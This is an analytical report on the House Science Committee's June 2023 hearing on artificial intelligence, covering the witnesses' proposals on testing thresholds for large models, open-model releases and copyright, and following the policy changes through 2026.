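# The House Science Committee's Hearing on Artificial Intelligence, June 22, 2023

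## The hearing, its witnesses and what Congress had to decide

The US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held a public hearing on artificial intelligence (AI) on Thursday, June 22, 2023. Five witnesses testified in room 2318 of the Rayburn House Office Building in Washington, from 10:02 a.m. to 12:08 p.m. The chairman, Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, asked them how to support AI's development so that it advances the national interest, a question he called perhaps the most important one about AI for Congress. The Government Publishing Office printed the proceedings as the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

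Before the hearing, members received a ten-page briefing known as the hearing charter, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It divided Lucas's question into six. Two were about education and jobs, and the others were about how Congress could steer AI toward public benefit, which research the government should fund because companies do not, the benefits and risks of openly available AI systems, and what would happen if the United States fell behind China. The witnesses mostly responded by asking Congress to put checks on the largest AI systems, decide how to treat systems that anyone can download, and pay for research, technical standards and outside testing.

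### AI in the first half of 2023

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by June members of Congress were trying it. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, read the committee a few paragraphs on AI and national security, then said ChatGPT had written them. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate panel in May and called for international governance of AI. The week before the House hearing, the European Parliament passed its draft of the AI Act, a law that sorts AI systems by risk.

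The Science Committee had taken up AI earlier than most. Its members developed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which set up a national strategy for AI research, development and standards. A subcommittee held a hearing on AI in September 2022, and the House Science Committee (2022) published the record. In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, released the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI systems.

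### What the committee could do

A House committee questions the agencies in its field and prepares bills for the full House. The Science Committee's field includes NIST, the National Science Foundation (which funds university research) and the Energy Department's research programs. It therefore usually acts through bills that give one of these agencies a task or authorize money for it. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* describes typical examples from 2024. One bill would have amended the 2020 act to establish an AI center, and another would have directed NIST to catalog how developers describe their systems' safety and security.

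The committee could not set up a general AI regulator by itself, because any such law needs both chambers and, normally, the president's signature, and much of the subject belongs to other committees. On the day of the Science Committee's hearing, Boudreaux testified to a House Oversight subcommittee about federal agencies' use of AI, such as face recognition at the Department of Homeland Security (*Ensuring That Government Use of Technology Serves the Public*, 2023). In December, the House Energy and Commerce Committee invited officials from the Departments of Energy and Commerce to a hearing on AI (*Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

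The division was clearest on copyright. Developers train their systems on text and images from the internet, much of it copyrighted. Zoe Lofgren of California, the ranking member (the committee's senior Democrat), asked whether anyone could identify the protected works in a system's training data. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the witnesses, answered that it was difficult but possible, and mentioned matching digital images. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chaired part of the session, thought a ban on copyrighted training material would leave AI useless in many fields. He gave the example of a system trained without the words "Super Bowl", which could not tell anyone when the game starts. "Super Bowl" is a trademark, which is a different kind of right, but the same concern applies to copyright. He preferred to build on fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work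 without the owner's consent.

That prompted Darrell Issa, another California Republican, to point out that he chaired the subcommittee responsible for fair use, which was not part of the Science Committee. Issa pressed the panel on whether copyright owners should be compensated, and Chowdhury said yes. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, left intellectual property alone because she sat with the others on the committee that handles it. The Science Committee had little power to settle the dispute, though it took up a good part of the morning.

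### Lucas and Lofgren

Lucas began with competition, saying that the United States still did the most sophisticated AI research but that the gap was narrowing. He cited a Stanford University ranking of universities by the number of AI papers published, in which nine of the top ten were Chinese. He expected the country that led in commercial and military AI to have a "decisive advantage" over its rivals, and he pointed to drones and fake images in the war in Ukraine. China was investing billions through state funds and favoring chosen companies. Lucas did not want the United States to copy this approach, and asked for strategic investments, a trained workforce and "proper safeguards without overregulation." He insisted that progress need not come at the expense of safety or fairness.

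But paper counts are weak evidence that the US lead is narrowing. Dewey Murdick, a witness whose research center studies Chinese technology, reminded members that China had more than four times the US population and would lead on many measures of quantity. He suggested also looking at patents, investment, talent and job postings. According to the House Science Committee's charter, private AI funding in 2022 was $47.4 billion in the United States and $13.4 billion in China. Citation shares, at 22% for Chinese papers and 24% for American ones, support Lucas's reading more. Even a close race does not settle how much to regulate, however, and Murdick thought fear of China should not deter the United States from overseeing its AI industry.

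Lofgren began with AI's benefits and risks. She listed misinformation, discrimination and near-term dangers to cybersecurity, then possible longer-term harm to the economy and national security. She noted that some people also feared threats to society's existence. She said regulation "may be necessary," provided it left room for innovation and American leadership. Existing law might cover some risks, she said, but others might need new rules. In the meantime, Congress could at least invest in research and the workforce. She singled out the shortage of computing power and training data outside large companies and the richest institutions.

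The two agreed on more than their opening statements might suggest. Both took credit for the 2020 act, wanted public money for research, and worried about regulating badly. Lofgren was more willing to say that new rules might come and hoped Congress would move quickly past fact-finding, but she did not propose any rules that morning.

### The terms of the discussion

Most of the argument concerned large language models, which are AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT runs on one. A model contains a very large set of numbers called parameters, and the parameter count is a rough measure of its size. During training, a computer has the model predict missing or upcoming words in a text, compares the prediction with the real words, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Training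 compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, written as a power of ten; 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Witnesses also spoke of foundation models, broad models that other developers build applications on.

Training had become very expensive. Estimates in the charter run from about $43,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to $4 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and more than $100 million for GPT-4. (The charter is less reliable on the growth of training compute since 2012. One page has a 300,000-fold increase and another a percentage that works out to ten times as much.)

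An open model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The witnesses mostly called such models "open source." Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending requests to its owner's computers, where the parameters stay. Some arrangements fall in between. OpenAI released GPT-2 openly but kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed.

Two safety practices, red teaming and know-your-customer screening, came up repeatedly. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its flaws. Know-your-customer screening, a term from banking, would require companies that supply computing power or models to check who their customers are.

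Obernolte disliked the phrase "trustworthy AI" because it gave human qualities to what he called just a piece of software. Jason Matheny, the first witness, compared trust in AI to trust in a seat belt or antilock brakes. He said people want to know whether a system behaves as predicted and is safe, reliable and robust in different conditions. Obernolte agreed that those properties could be measured, but he still thought the word "trustworthy" misled people.

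### The five witnesses

Matheny was president and chief executive of RAND, a nonprofit policy research organization. He had earlier worked on technology policy in the White House and directed IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) asked above all for government-backed safety checks: risk assessments before developers train very large models, tests before they release them, and mandatory reports on the biggest projects.

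Shahin Farshchi was a general partner at Lux Capital, a venture capital firm with $5 billion under management, where he had backed companies in chips, rockets, driverless cars and AI. His chief concern was competition, which his *Written Testimony Before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2023) proposed to address by authorizing and funding the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a plan to give researchers shared computing power and data at public expense.

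Clément Delangue was co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers had shared more than 200,000 open models. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (Delangue, 2023), he argued that Congress should encourage open research and open models for the sake of both safety and competition.

Rumman Chowdhury, a data and social scientist, was a Responsible AI Fellow at Harvard University and had led work on AI ethics at the consulting firm Accenture and at Twitter. Chowdhury's *Submitted Written Testimony for Full Committee Hearing of the House of Representatives* (2023) mainly called for independent researchers to get access to AI systems, money to test them and protection from lawsuits when they report flaws.

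Dewey Murdick headed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, and had held senior analysis and science posts at the Department of Homeland Security. He asked Congress to invest in people, from school pupils to skilled immigrants. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023), he also asked it to check continually whether its AI policies were working.

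Several of the five witnesses had a stake in what they recommended. Lucas said while introducing Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, that Farshchi's investment firm, Lux Capital, had led the company's latest funding round. Farshchi was open about this. His written examples of American innovation were all Lux investments: Hugging Face, the military technology company Anduril, the model developer MosaicML, and two firms that test or monitor AI systems, Applied Intuition and Fiddler. When he warned that Microsoft, Google and Amazon controlled too much computing power, he was also describing a problem for the startups that Lux finances. The warning may still be right, but his and Delangue's agreement on openness should not count as two independent opinions.

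Chowdhury asked for public investment in red-teaming, a practice she was helping to build. She was co-organizing a large public red-teaming contest for that summer and said such efforts relied heavily on volunteers and on corporate or nonprofit funding. RAND, which Matheny led, manages four federally funded research centers.

Members heard a lot about the largest developers that morning, but no one on the panel came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta, the companies the charter named as doing most of the research at the frontier. Lucas expected further hearings, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was a witness at one of them, the House Science Committee's *Federal Science Agencies and the Promise of AI in Driving Scientific Discoveries* (2024).

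### The record and its limits

Each witness spoke for five minutes and submitted a longer written statement. Sixteen members, ten Democrats and six Republicans, then asked questions. Several members ran out of time and promised to send more questions in writing. The committee's printed record has an appendix of post-hearing answers from every witness except Chowdhury.

The written statements matter because the spoken versions were so condensed. Matheny, for instance, read out one numerical threshold for reporting large AI projects, but his written statement gave two more. Speakers also sometimes added points that were not in their written statements. Lofgren (2023), in *Ranking Member Lofgren Opening Statement for Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, hoped that artists and AI companies would reach an agreement over copyright. At the hearing, she added that Congress might need to step in if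 they did not.

The testimony is good evidence of what five informed people proposed in mid-2023 and why, but much weaker evidence that their proposals would work. Matheny argued that government safety testing had helped American aviation and pharmaceuticals win consumers' trust and lead their markets, and that it could do the same for AI. The history is plausible, but he offered no study of it, and AI may not follow the pattern. A note in his statement distinguishes testimony from RAND's research publications, which go through the organization's quality review. Murdick wrote that the government had no comprehensive way to find out whether its technology policies achieved their aims.

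The official record dates the hearing to June 22, 2023, but Chowdhury's written statement is dated July 22. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) also gives the July date, though Hendrix posted it on the website Tech Policy Press on June 25.

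## Testing and reporting the largest models

Jason Matheny of RAND came closer than any other witness to asking for regulation when he proposed safety checks for the largest models. He argued, partly on commercial grounds, that a serious accident or misuse of AI in the United States could make the country lose its lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power.

### The checks Matheny proposed

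The written statement by Matheny spreads these checks over two of his five recommendations. A developer would meet them in roughly this order:

1. A company that builds or sells a large computing cluster, for example one with more than 1,000 AI chips, reports it to the government.
2. The developer assesses the risks of a planned model before training it. If it rents computing power, the cloud company first checks who it is (know-your-customer screening).
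3. The developer reports any very large training run, for example one above 10^26 operations.
4. Before deploying the model, the developer evaluates its safety and has a red team attack it.
5. The developer reports a very large finished model, for example one with more than 100 billion parameters. It also screens its own customers and protects the model from theft.

All three figures were examples, and Matheny did not explain how he arrived at them. He had already raised the risk of theft in April 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that he worried about AI being used to develop cyber and biological weapons, most likely with models stolen from the United States or built with American technology. Someone who copies a model's parameters can run it without the owner's safeguards, and a check done only at release would do nothing about a model stolen earlier.

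Matheny wanted to impose the screening and security requirements through federal contracts. During questions he extended the idea to testing, according to the House Science Committee's record. Federal agencies that buy cloud services would require the provider to set safety conditions for all its customers. A startup with no government business would then have to test its model if its cloud provider had a federal contract.

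Matheny compared this to the Common Rule, the federal policy that protects people who take part in research. He said a research organization with a federal contract must ensure that its partners follow the rule, even if they have no such contract themselves. The comparison is somewhat loose because the Common Rule mainly covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and partners come under it by joining such research. Matheny's condition would reach customers whose projects had nothing to do with the government.

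A few contracts could cover much of the industry. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that only about three companies had enough computing power for the largest language models. But the contracts would not cover a developer with its own data center and no federal contracts, or one that rented from a foreign cloud company. They also may not work for Matheny's reports, which he wanted from companies generally. Requiring those reports would take a law or some existing emergency power.

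Another problem was the scarcity of good tests. In the same statement, Matheny asked Congress to fund research into general methods for evaluating AI systems before deployment, so researchers had yet to develop some of the tests he wanted developers to run.

### What the thresholds would have caught

Matheny's three figures look like three measures of the same thing, but they are far apart. A common approximation for training a language model is

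training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model exactly at the size threshold of 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^24, operations. That is roughly an eightieth of 10^26. To reach 10^26 with a model of this size, the developer would need about 167 trillion tokens.

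The cluster threshold is also low. If each of 1,000 chips sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the whole cluster performs 4 × 10^17 a second. It could train the model above in about five weeks but would take about eight years to reach 10^26 operations. A developer would need around 32,000 such chips to finish a 10^26 run in 90 days.

The choice of threshold greatly affects which models a rule covers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so a rule based on 10^26 alone would not have covered it. BLOOM, an open model that Clément Delangue of Hugging Face praised at the hearing, has 176 billion parameters and would have crossed the size threshold but not the other two. Its developers trained it on 384 chips and about 366 billion tokens, using less than a two-hundredth of 10^26 operations.

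Parameter count is probably the worst of the three measures. A small model trained on more text can outperform a larger one, and many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Compute tracks a model's cost and ability more closely. Members heard only the 10^26 figure, so they had no reason to ask about the mismatch.

### Regulating uses or testing models

Frank Lucas, the chairman, asked whether the government should regulate particular uses of AI or restrict its development more broadly. Many agencies could already regulate particular uses. The Department of Transportation, for example, can set standards that driverless cars must meet.

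Delangue favored rules for particular uses of AI. He compared AI to software, which has so many applications that it makes more sense to regulate its use in risky fields than to regulate software in general. People working in other fields could then keep building without much interference.

Driverless cars show how this can work. Shahin Farshchi, the venture capitalist on the panel, suggested comparing them with human drivers. If people cause an accident every 100,000 miles, an automated car should have to do at least as well before it is allowed on the road. Farshchi thought the field was still "two steps away" from a framework for such audits, but the job and the standard are clear for driverless cars.

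Matheny replied that for large general models "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases." The same model might write advertisements, tutor children and help someone break into a computer network. No agency is responsible for it when training ends, and criminals will not disclose how they intend to use it. Rules for specific uses seem insufficient on their own for such a broad technology, at least where one misuse could do great damage.

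Red teaming can reveal flaws in a model, but it cannot prove that none remain, because the testers must guess which dangers to look for. Model testing is compatible with regulating particular products. Matheny wanted tests only for very large models, which would leave transportation or medical regulators free to set product standards.

Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, worried that overregulation would push AI development abroad. Dewey Murdick of Georgetown's CSET said that after the United States restricted dealings with China in the satellite industry, European and Japanese companies developed satellites without American export-controlled parts and gained market share. Customer screening that applied only to American cloud companies could have a similar effect. But Rumman Chowdhury, the Harvard fellow, thought clear rules could help business. In her work with large companies, she said, 99%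 of decisions not to use an AI system were made because the company could not trust or predict the results, including whether it might break the law.

### Licensing or registration

Lofgren distinguished between licensing, in which the government gives permission, and registration, which lets it keep watch and step in to prevent harm. She leaned toward registration. She said that Congress often knew too little to design a licensing system and that even the creators of large models did not fully understand them. Registration might still allow outside auditors to do their work.

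Chowdhury did not want high school and college students to need a license to experiment. She suggested that licensing might begin at a certain scale of impact, such as the number of people using a product. This test would cover different systems from Matheny's thresholds. It could require a license for a cheap model with millions of users, but not for an enormous unreleased one.

The reports Matheny proposed resemble registration. His proposed tests are harder to classify because he did not say who would judge the results or what would happen to a model that failed. The tests would amount to licensing if officials could block a release. If developers only had to run the tests, a company could find a serious danger and release the model anyway.

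### Present harms and future weapons

Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, brought up *Terminator* and asked what guardrails would keep people safe. Chowdhury said such scenarios were very far off and that Congress should focus on current harms. She mentioned patients denied care or insurance because of badly specified models, and people of color whom an algorithm had wrongly kept off kidney transplant lists.

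Matheny was more concerned about weapons. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reported that two months before the hearing he had warned senators of "grave risks" from the use of large models in cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. At the House hearing he told Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, that models able to write code might one day produce capable cyberweapons cheaply and on a scale that even governments could not manage at the time. He added that AI could also strengthen defenses, and research should try to give defenders the advantage.

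Chowdhury's examples are still valid, but they call for different rules. An algorithm that ranks transplant patients may need only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, so Matheny's thresholds would never cover it. Health regulators could test it against current medical practice, as Matheny recommended for medical AI.

### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, four months after the hearing. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president emergency powers over industry, to make companies tell the government about powerful new models, share their safety test results, and describe how they protected the models from theft. It did not require companies to get the government's approval before releasing a model.

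The order's thresholds only partly matched Matheny's. The general training threshold was the same, 10^26 operations, but the order lowered it to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The cluster threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. Reaching it would take about 100,000 chips with peaks of about 10^15 each, a hundred times Matheny's number of chips. The order's customer screening focused on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

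Most of the order was closer to Delangue's approach. At a later House hearing, one speaker pointed out that the order mainly told agencies to deal with specific high-risk uses and did not regulate the technology itself.

RAND helped with the order, though accounts differ on how much. Politico reported on its role in December 2023, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the report in a hostile letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). According to Cruz, Politico found that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section with the reporting rules. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

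Cruz also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations from *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), a RAND official's Senate testimony from September 2023. RAND later said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that its researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked for it, according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. In both accounts RAND staff advised the White House, and the accounts differ mostly on whether that advice amounted to drafting.

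Cruz's letter correctly put RAND's 2023 funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy at $16 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* (2023) lists a gift of $10.5 million in October, and the foundation describes another of $5.5 million, both for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Cruz was less accurate in calling the foundation the charitable arm of AI companies. Its main funders were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), though Moskovitz was a major early investor in Anthropic. This connection is a good reason to examine RAND's advice carefully, but donors often support people who already agree with them.

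The shared figure of 10^26 does not show that the hearing led to the order. RAND's researchers were advising the White House directly, and officials could have taken the number from other specialists.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months. His administration said the order had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

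### State laws with the same threshold

California and New York then passed laws of their own. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. New York later amended its act to bring it closer to California's.

| | Training threshold | Other thresholds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny's examples | 10^26 operations | 1,000 AI chips; 100 billion parameters | Proposal |
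| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations a second | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The revenue test largely exempts universities and small companies, and neither state's law sets a threshold based on parameter count. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and secure their models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York requires reports within 72 hours.

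These laws give the public more information than Matheny asked for, since the reports he proposed would have gone to the government. But they let developers choose most of their own tests, and they do not require cloud companies to screen customers. It is also unclear how much such laws reduce the danger. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) calls the effectiveness of existing legal and policy measures uncertain. Their study for RAND surveyed 24 American experts, so it can show which measures specialists expect to work but not whether those measures work.

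### Federal review in 2026

The Trump administration changed course in 2026. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute under Biden, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Fortune (2026). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that officials were also considering a formal government review of new models.

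On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) calls the order a significant shift in the federal approach. White House AI adviser David Sacks said the order expressly forbade a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

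Matheny wanted the government to use federal contracts to make cloud companies pass safety conditions on to their customers. A presidential memorandum of June 6 used federal contracts for a different purpose, letting the government end those with technology suppliers that repeatedly acted against administration policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

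Government actions soon made the voluntary framework look less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October the law and national security publication Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

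Officials are deciding on releases before Congress has settled how they should do it, which is close to what Lofgren feared in 2023. The government can now stop a dangerous model, which Biden's reporting rules did not provide for. But developers have little advance guidance on what would make a model unacceptable. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

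## Whether to release models openly

The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 because the company controlled access to them. Nobody can withdraw an open model this way, since anyone who has downloaded its parameters can keep running it. But Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the main advocate of openness at the hearing, thought it made AI safer as well as more competitive.

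### Delangue's argument

Delangue began with the history of the field. In 2017 researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which described the transformer, a design that lets a model weigh each word of a text against the others. OpenAI built ChatGPT on it, and the T stands for "transformer." Delangue also mentioned papers on BERT, a Google language model, and on latent diffusion, a technique for generating images. Developers everywhere were using free American software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow to build and train their models. Without it, he said in the record printed by the House Science Committee, the United States might not be leading in AI. (Two of the five software packages he listed, transformers and diffusers, are Hugging Face's own.)

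This is good evidence for publishing research and sharing software. It is weaker evidence for releasing finished models, because OpenAI used the same published research to build GPT-4 and kept that model closed. The research also came from more than one country, and the latent diffusion paper was written mostly by researchers at German universities.

Delangue then argued that openness spreads the economic gains. A small company cannot spend $100 million on training, but it can download a finished model and adjust it with its own data. He had seen marble cutters use AI to identify materials and print shops use it to design T-shirts. Many such businesses need only a small, cheap model, just as a bank's customer chatbot does not need to answer questions unrelated to banking.

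He said that about 15,000 companies and other organizations used Hugging Face, and that developers had added 5,000 of its more than 200,000 open models in the previous week. These figures show that sharing models is easy and popular, but not how many of the models anyone uses or how much money small firms make from them.

Delangue argued that openness helps safety because universities, nonprofits and governments can inspect an open system for biases and security flaws without relying on the developer's account. In his written statement, he admitted that a fully open system could attract malicious actors, but said a closed one could hide illegal or harmful training data. He proposed managing the risks with documentation, limits on who can download sensitive models, staged releases, and moderation by the platform's users, an approach he called "ethical openness."

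### Watermarks and BLOOM

Delangue gave two examples of openness helping safety. In the first, researchers at the University of Maryland developed a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies text as a model's work. Before the model picks each word, a program uses the preceding word to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then makes the green words slightly more likely. Readers should not notice the pattern, but someone who knows the rule can detect it by counting the green words.

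If half the vocabulary is green, 200 words of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones. The standard deviation is the square root of 200 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 7. A passage with 140 green words is therefore more than five standard deviations above the average, which would almost never happen by chance.

The watermarking researchers needed an open model because they had to change its word probabilities, which a service that returned only finished text would not have allowed. They used OPT, which Meta had released in 2022. The watermark works better as a safeguard on closed models, because a person running an open model can leave it out.

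The second example was BLOOM, an open language model from BigScience, a research collaboration that included Hugging Face. Delangue told members that Stanford had found it the model most compliant with the EU AI Act, then still a draft. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) had published the study, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, a week before the hearing. They found 22 requirements for model developers in the European Parliament's text and chose the 12 they could assess from public information. Two of the researchers independently graded ten developers from 0 to 4 on each of the 12, for a maximum of 48 points, and the whole team settled the differences.

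Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) and Tech Brew (2023) reported some of the totals:

| Model or developer | Release | Points out of 48 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Open | 36 | 75% |
| Google's PaLM 2 | Closed | 27 | 56% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | Closed | 25 | 52% |
| Meta's LLaMA | Open | 21 | 44% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 7 | 15% |
| Aleph Alpha | Closed | 5 | 10% |

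Delangue wrote in his statement that BLOOM scored "above 75%," but it scored exactly 75%. Bommasani and colleagues had written "at least 75%." The error is trivial, and BLOOM still came first by a wide margin.

It is less clear that the score measured safety. Many of the 12 requirements were about disclosure, and the ten that the researchers left out included some of the most substantive. Open developers did well on reporting their data and computing power, with the nonprofit EleutherAI getting 19 points out of 20. Closed developers did better on deployment, with 11 out of 12 for PaLM 2, because they can see and control how people use their models. Closed developers also scored higher on reducing risks, according to Axios. LLaMA, which the study counted as open, scored below both PaLM 2 and GPT-4.

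A developer could also disclose much more without releasing its model openly. BLOOM's makers, for instance, published the carbon emissions from its training, and a closed developer could do the same. A developer that matched the better of BLOOM's and OpenAI's grades on each requirement would score 42 points. Open and closed developers had different weaknesses, and the researchers thought both could fix many of their own. The law then changed. After negotiators had agreed on a final version, *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), from Stanford's research center, described the scores as an initial assessment of Parliament's position.

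### What safeguards can do after a release

Documentation helps honest developers learn what a model does badly, but it does little to stop someone who wants to misuse the model. Limits on downloading can help, but only until one approved user shares the files. Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone posted the parameters online. Two weeks before the hearing, senators asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak and the danger of fraud and malware, according to VentureBeat's *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned with American interests*.

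Delangue also recommended safety filters and licenses that forbid harmful uses. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) later examined such measures in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024); "weights" is another word for parameters. NTIA found that people could remove an open model's safeguards through further training and then share the altered version. It also said restrictive licenses were hard to enforce. Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, but anyone who already has a copy can still share it elsewhere. Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models, but the models' owners can watch for abuse and cut off access.

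In July 2026, the research group AI Forensics published a report on how Hugging Face's platform enabled people to make intimate images of others without consent. Two days later, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Delangue to ask about his company's controls on tools that outsiders hosted on the platform. Moderation should be easiest for such tools, because Hugging Face runs the website they are on.

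### Matheny's and Lieu's objections

Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, asked how the country could keep basic research open without helping its enemies. Jason Matheny of RAND wanted caution with the largest models because researchers were still learning how people might misuse them. He recommended requiring developers to red team these models before publishing them, since afterward "we're unable to take it back."

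Delangue replied that secrecy had slowed the United States more than China for several years, but he gave no evidence for the comparison. He also did not answer Matheny's concern about misuse, because a model that helps someone attack a hospital network is dangerous whichever country leads in AI. Testing does not require secrecy, since a developer could still release a model that passed, although the tests would take time and money that small groups might not have.

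Delangue and Matheny agreed on much. Delangue wanted better risk evaluations and more money for NIST. Releasing a model in stages gives researchers time to find problems before everyone has it. Matheny's caution applied only to the largest models. The two disagreed over whether the law should require safeguards. Delangue preferred to leave them mostly to developers and platforms, with regulation for particular risky uses.

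Matheny made the stronger case for models that could do great damage. A staged release helps only if the developer is willing to stop, and a company competing with others has strong reasons to continue. For a small translation model, though, a legal duty to test would mainly discourage people from sharing it.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, generally supported open source but asked how America could lead if its rivals copied everything. Delangue answered that America already led because of openness, and that its lead had shrunk as companies became more secretive. Lieu was happy with open research but had doubts about giving away products, and he could not see how companies would make money from them. He had met an immigrant chief executive who was designing a much faster chip, and he thought such people came to the United States partly because its laws protected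 their inventions.

Lieu was right to separate research from products. A country can gain a lot when a company publishes its ideas, as Google did with the transformer, but the company may keep little of that gain. OpenAI beat Google to a popular chatbot. Four days after the hearing, a deal partly answered Lieu's question about making money. The software company Databricks agreed to buy MosaicML, which released open language models, for about $1.3 billion. MosaicML earned its revenue by helping customers train and run their own models.

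Shahin Farshchi, whose firm had invested in both MosaicML and Hugging Face, advised Congress in his written statement to question anyone who cited competition or safety to justify a lack of transparency. OpenAI had cited both as reasons for withholding GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and data. Farshchi's advice is sensible, but it does not imply that companies should release their models' parameters. A government could require OpenAI to report all four details, publicly or in confidence, while letting it keep the parameters private.

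### Copyright

Delangue also thought openness could help with the copyright dispute. Darrell Issa had complained that AI companies had taken nearly everything ever published and now called it fair use because they "stole big." He said students pay for the books they learn from.

Delangue compared Hugging Face to a library. He said that society lets people borrow books because this serves the public, and that it might likewise accept the use of copyrighted work in open science while treating private commercial use differently. Openness would also let people see which works a developer had used, but only if the developer published the training data as well as the parameters, and many developers of open models do not. Companies can also download open models and make money from them, which weakens the library comparison.

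In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training on books was fair use in cases against Anthropic, whose models are closed, and Meta, whose model was open. The judge in the Anthropic case also held that the company could not keep a library of pirated books, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

### Federal policy since the hearing

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to study open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments and reported in July 2024. It tried to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond what already exists from closed models, search engines and other technology. By this standard, an open model that gives instructions found in any library adds very little risk.

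NTIA concluded that the evidence justified neither restricting open models nor promising never to restrict them. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government to leave them alone for now and monitor new risks, including how quickly open models acquired the abilities of closed ones. That was close to what Delangue wanted. But NTIA recognized that waiting had a serious problem, because evidence of danger might appear only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model, and an open model can't be withdrawn once it is released.

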